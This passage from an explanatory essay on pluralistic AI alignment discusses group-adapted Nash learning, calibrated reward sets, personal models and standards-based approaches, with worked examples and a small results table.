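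This implies a welfare guarantee. If raters choose according to the noisy model used earlier, with temperature parameter $\eta$, each group's distortion approaches at most $D(\eta)$, the limit that Nash learning achieves for the population as a whole. Distortion here compares the group's average utility with its average utility under the best fixed lottery for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response and the drift limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, so the group loses almost nothing. Across the whole population, the policy can even do better than any fixed lottery. If half the users want only A, half want only B and the groups reveal which, the policy can give everyone what they want, while a fixed lottery satisfies users half the time on average.

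Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, expertise and having children. A second test used ratings of six answers that a language model, playing different characters, gave to a question about why the sky is blue. The table gives the average distortion in the worst-served group.

| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
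|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same lottery for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the worst-served group got about 93% of the best available welfare from the adapted policy and 78% from ordinary Nash learning. Serving all four coffees in equal shares achieved 89% without training, partly because the drift limit kept every policy and benchmark fairly close to equal shares. The theorem explains little of these results, because raters made no random errors in the main tests, and $D(\eta)$ then has no upper limit. Even with noisy raters, 3,000 comparisons are too few for the theorem to guarantee anything to a group of half the respondents or fewer.

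The developer has to name the groups before training and know who belongs to each one during both training and use. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a separate sample of the ratings. People whose preferences are unusual for some other reason are covered only by the guarantees for the larger groups they belong to. Naming more groups requires little extra data, but the developer has to ask users about themselves, and they may be less willing to disclose their religion than their taste in coffee.

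### Several rewards that reproduce the split

Groups are unnecessary if the aim is only to preserve disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set $r_1,\dots,r_k$ whose weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ add up to 1. The set is perfectly calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favour $y$ equals the pooled win probability:

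$$\sum_{j:\; r_j(x,y) > r_j(x,y')} \alpha_j \;=\; P_x(y \succ y').$$

In the job-offer example, a weighted mix of two rewards matches the comparisons exactly. One reward ranks A over B over C and has weight 0.55, and the other ranks B over C over A and has weight 0.45. A mix of three equally weighted rewards exactly matches the balanced Condorcet cycle, which no single score can represent.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for one prompt with known win probabilities. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. If we pick $k$ raters at random and weight their rewards equally, the expected squared error on any pair is at most $1/(4k)$. So some set of 25 rewards has a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, however many raters there are.

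In practice, the developer doesn't have the raters' own rewards, so the training method fits one reward to the recorded vote shares, then fits each further reward to the remaining error, adjusting the weights each time. On four datasets, two to four rewards had a lower squared error than the theoretical minimum for a single reward that picks a winner in each pair.

That minimum is easy to beat when raters are closely divided. Any reward paired with its exact opposite, each weighted one half, predicts an even split every time. This pair is useless, yet its error is below the minimum whenever the majority's average share is under 75%. The average share was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so the improvement on those datasets may mean very little. The improvement is more informative for a set of Reddit summaries, where the average was 84%. The average was 76% in the remaining dataset,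 but models, not people, supplied its scores.

Calibration also does not determine what the chatbot should do. Halpern and colleagues suggest training one policy per reward and then showing users several answers, merging the answers into one, letting users choose a policy, or drawing a policy at random according to the weights. Pairwise comparisons do not determine which responses a random draw can produce. Two equally weighted rewards that rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A split every comparison evenly, as do two that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, but a random draw never gives B in the first case and never gives A in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the number of people who rank each response first cannot be determined from pairwise data, and that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on very sensitive questions.

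They also show how to remove rewards that disagree with most raters most of the time, with a limited loss of calibration. A removed reward may favour dangerous answers, but it could equally represent the considered view of a small minority, and it's impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

### Personal models

If every user had a personal model, there would be no disagreement to pool. In the job-offer example, the 55 would get the firm answer and the 45 the balanced one. With the utilities used earlier, everyone would get the maximum of 1. The best single answer gives an average of 0.945 if the 45 care more and 0.91 if the 55 do. The gain is modest because one answer was already a good compromise in each case. It would be much larger if each side found the other's favourite worthless.

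One person rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a reward model for that person alone. Brodkey and colleagues describe methods that share features between users, sort users into clusters, or predict a new group's preferences from a few examples. These methods depend on users resembling one another in ways the model can detect, so they probably work worst for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from a personal model.

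Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of rewards partly because they worry that extreme personalisation will reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. A small set may not prevent this, since a user who always chooses the same one of four policies never sees responses from the other three.

Personal models also do not satisfy nosy preferences, the preferences about other people's choices that Sen's theorem relies on. If the 45 think a chatbot should not make such decisions for anyone, giving them a cautious chatbot does not change the firm advice that the other 55 receive. Personalisation treats their view as a matter of taste, like a preference for short replies. That may be right, but the same reasoning would let a fraudster have a chatbot that writes convincing scams. Individual users cannot decide alone which settings they may change and which limits apply to everyone, so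 someone has to make that decision for all of them.

### Whether preferences are the right input

Every method so far starts from what people prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should instead align an assistant with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. We judge a careers adviser partly by whether the advice fits the client's circumstances, not only by whether clients like it. By that standard, a firm recommendation to someone who has said nothing about the job is poor advice even if 55% of raters prefer it. Flattery is a clearer example of the same problem, because flattering answers would not become good even if every rater preferred them.

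Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, focus more on people whose claims conflict. They propose that AI systems follow principles that come from a fair process and that we can justify to the people affected. Unlike the pivot mechanism, a fair principle could protect people from harm without charging them for it. It could also disregard a preference that others be treated badly, even though a count of preferences would include it.

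Both proposals still depend on who takes part. Baum's *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* (2020) argues that designers must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before any vote takes place. A vote cannot settle whose views count, because the result depends on who is allowed to vote. Suppose 55 of a chatbot's 100 users favour some behaviour and 45 oppose it, while 20 non-users would suffer from it and also oppose it. If only users decide who may vote, the 55 can exclude the 20 non-users and win. If all 120 people decide, the 65 opponents can include the non-users and win.

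One objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and to Gabriel and Keeling is that agreeing on standards is itself a collective choice. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutions in their 2026 survey, and it also applies to professional standards and fair principles, because people still need a procedure for deciding what counts as "appropriate" or "fair". If people can rank three possible standards in any order, Arrow's theorem applies to a rule that combines their rankings. If they judge connected principles one at a time, List and Pettit's theorem applies.

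This reply works against the claim that standards make aggregation unnecessary. It is a weaker defence of pooling preferences between responses, because it does not show that the two kinds of input are equally good. Someone who argues for a standard has to give reasons that others can examine, but a rater can click on the longer answer without giving any. People may also agree on what an adviser owes a client even if they disagree about which of two answers they would enjoy more, and the impossibility theorems matter less when people disagree less. A group may need to choose a standard collectively and still choose a bad one, and critics can then explain what is wrong with it.

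Standards offer the greatest advantage in roles where people already broadly accept them, as in medicine and law. A general-purpose chatbot acts as tutor, friend, editor and adviser, sometimes within one conversation, and few established standards cover that combination. When the choice is between a firm and a balanced answer, or a long and a short one, a standard may rule out the worst responses but leave several that people could reasonably want. Preferences are then a sensible way to choose among them.
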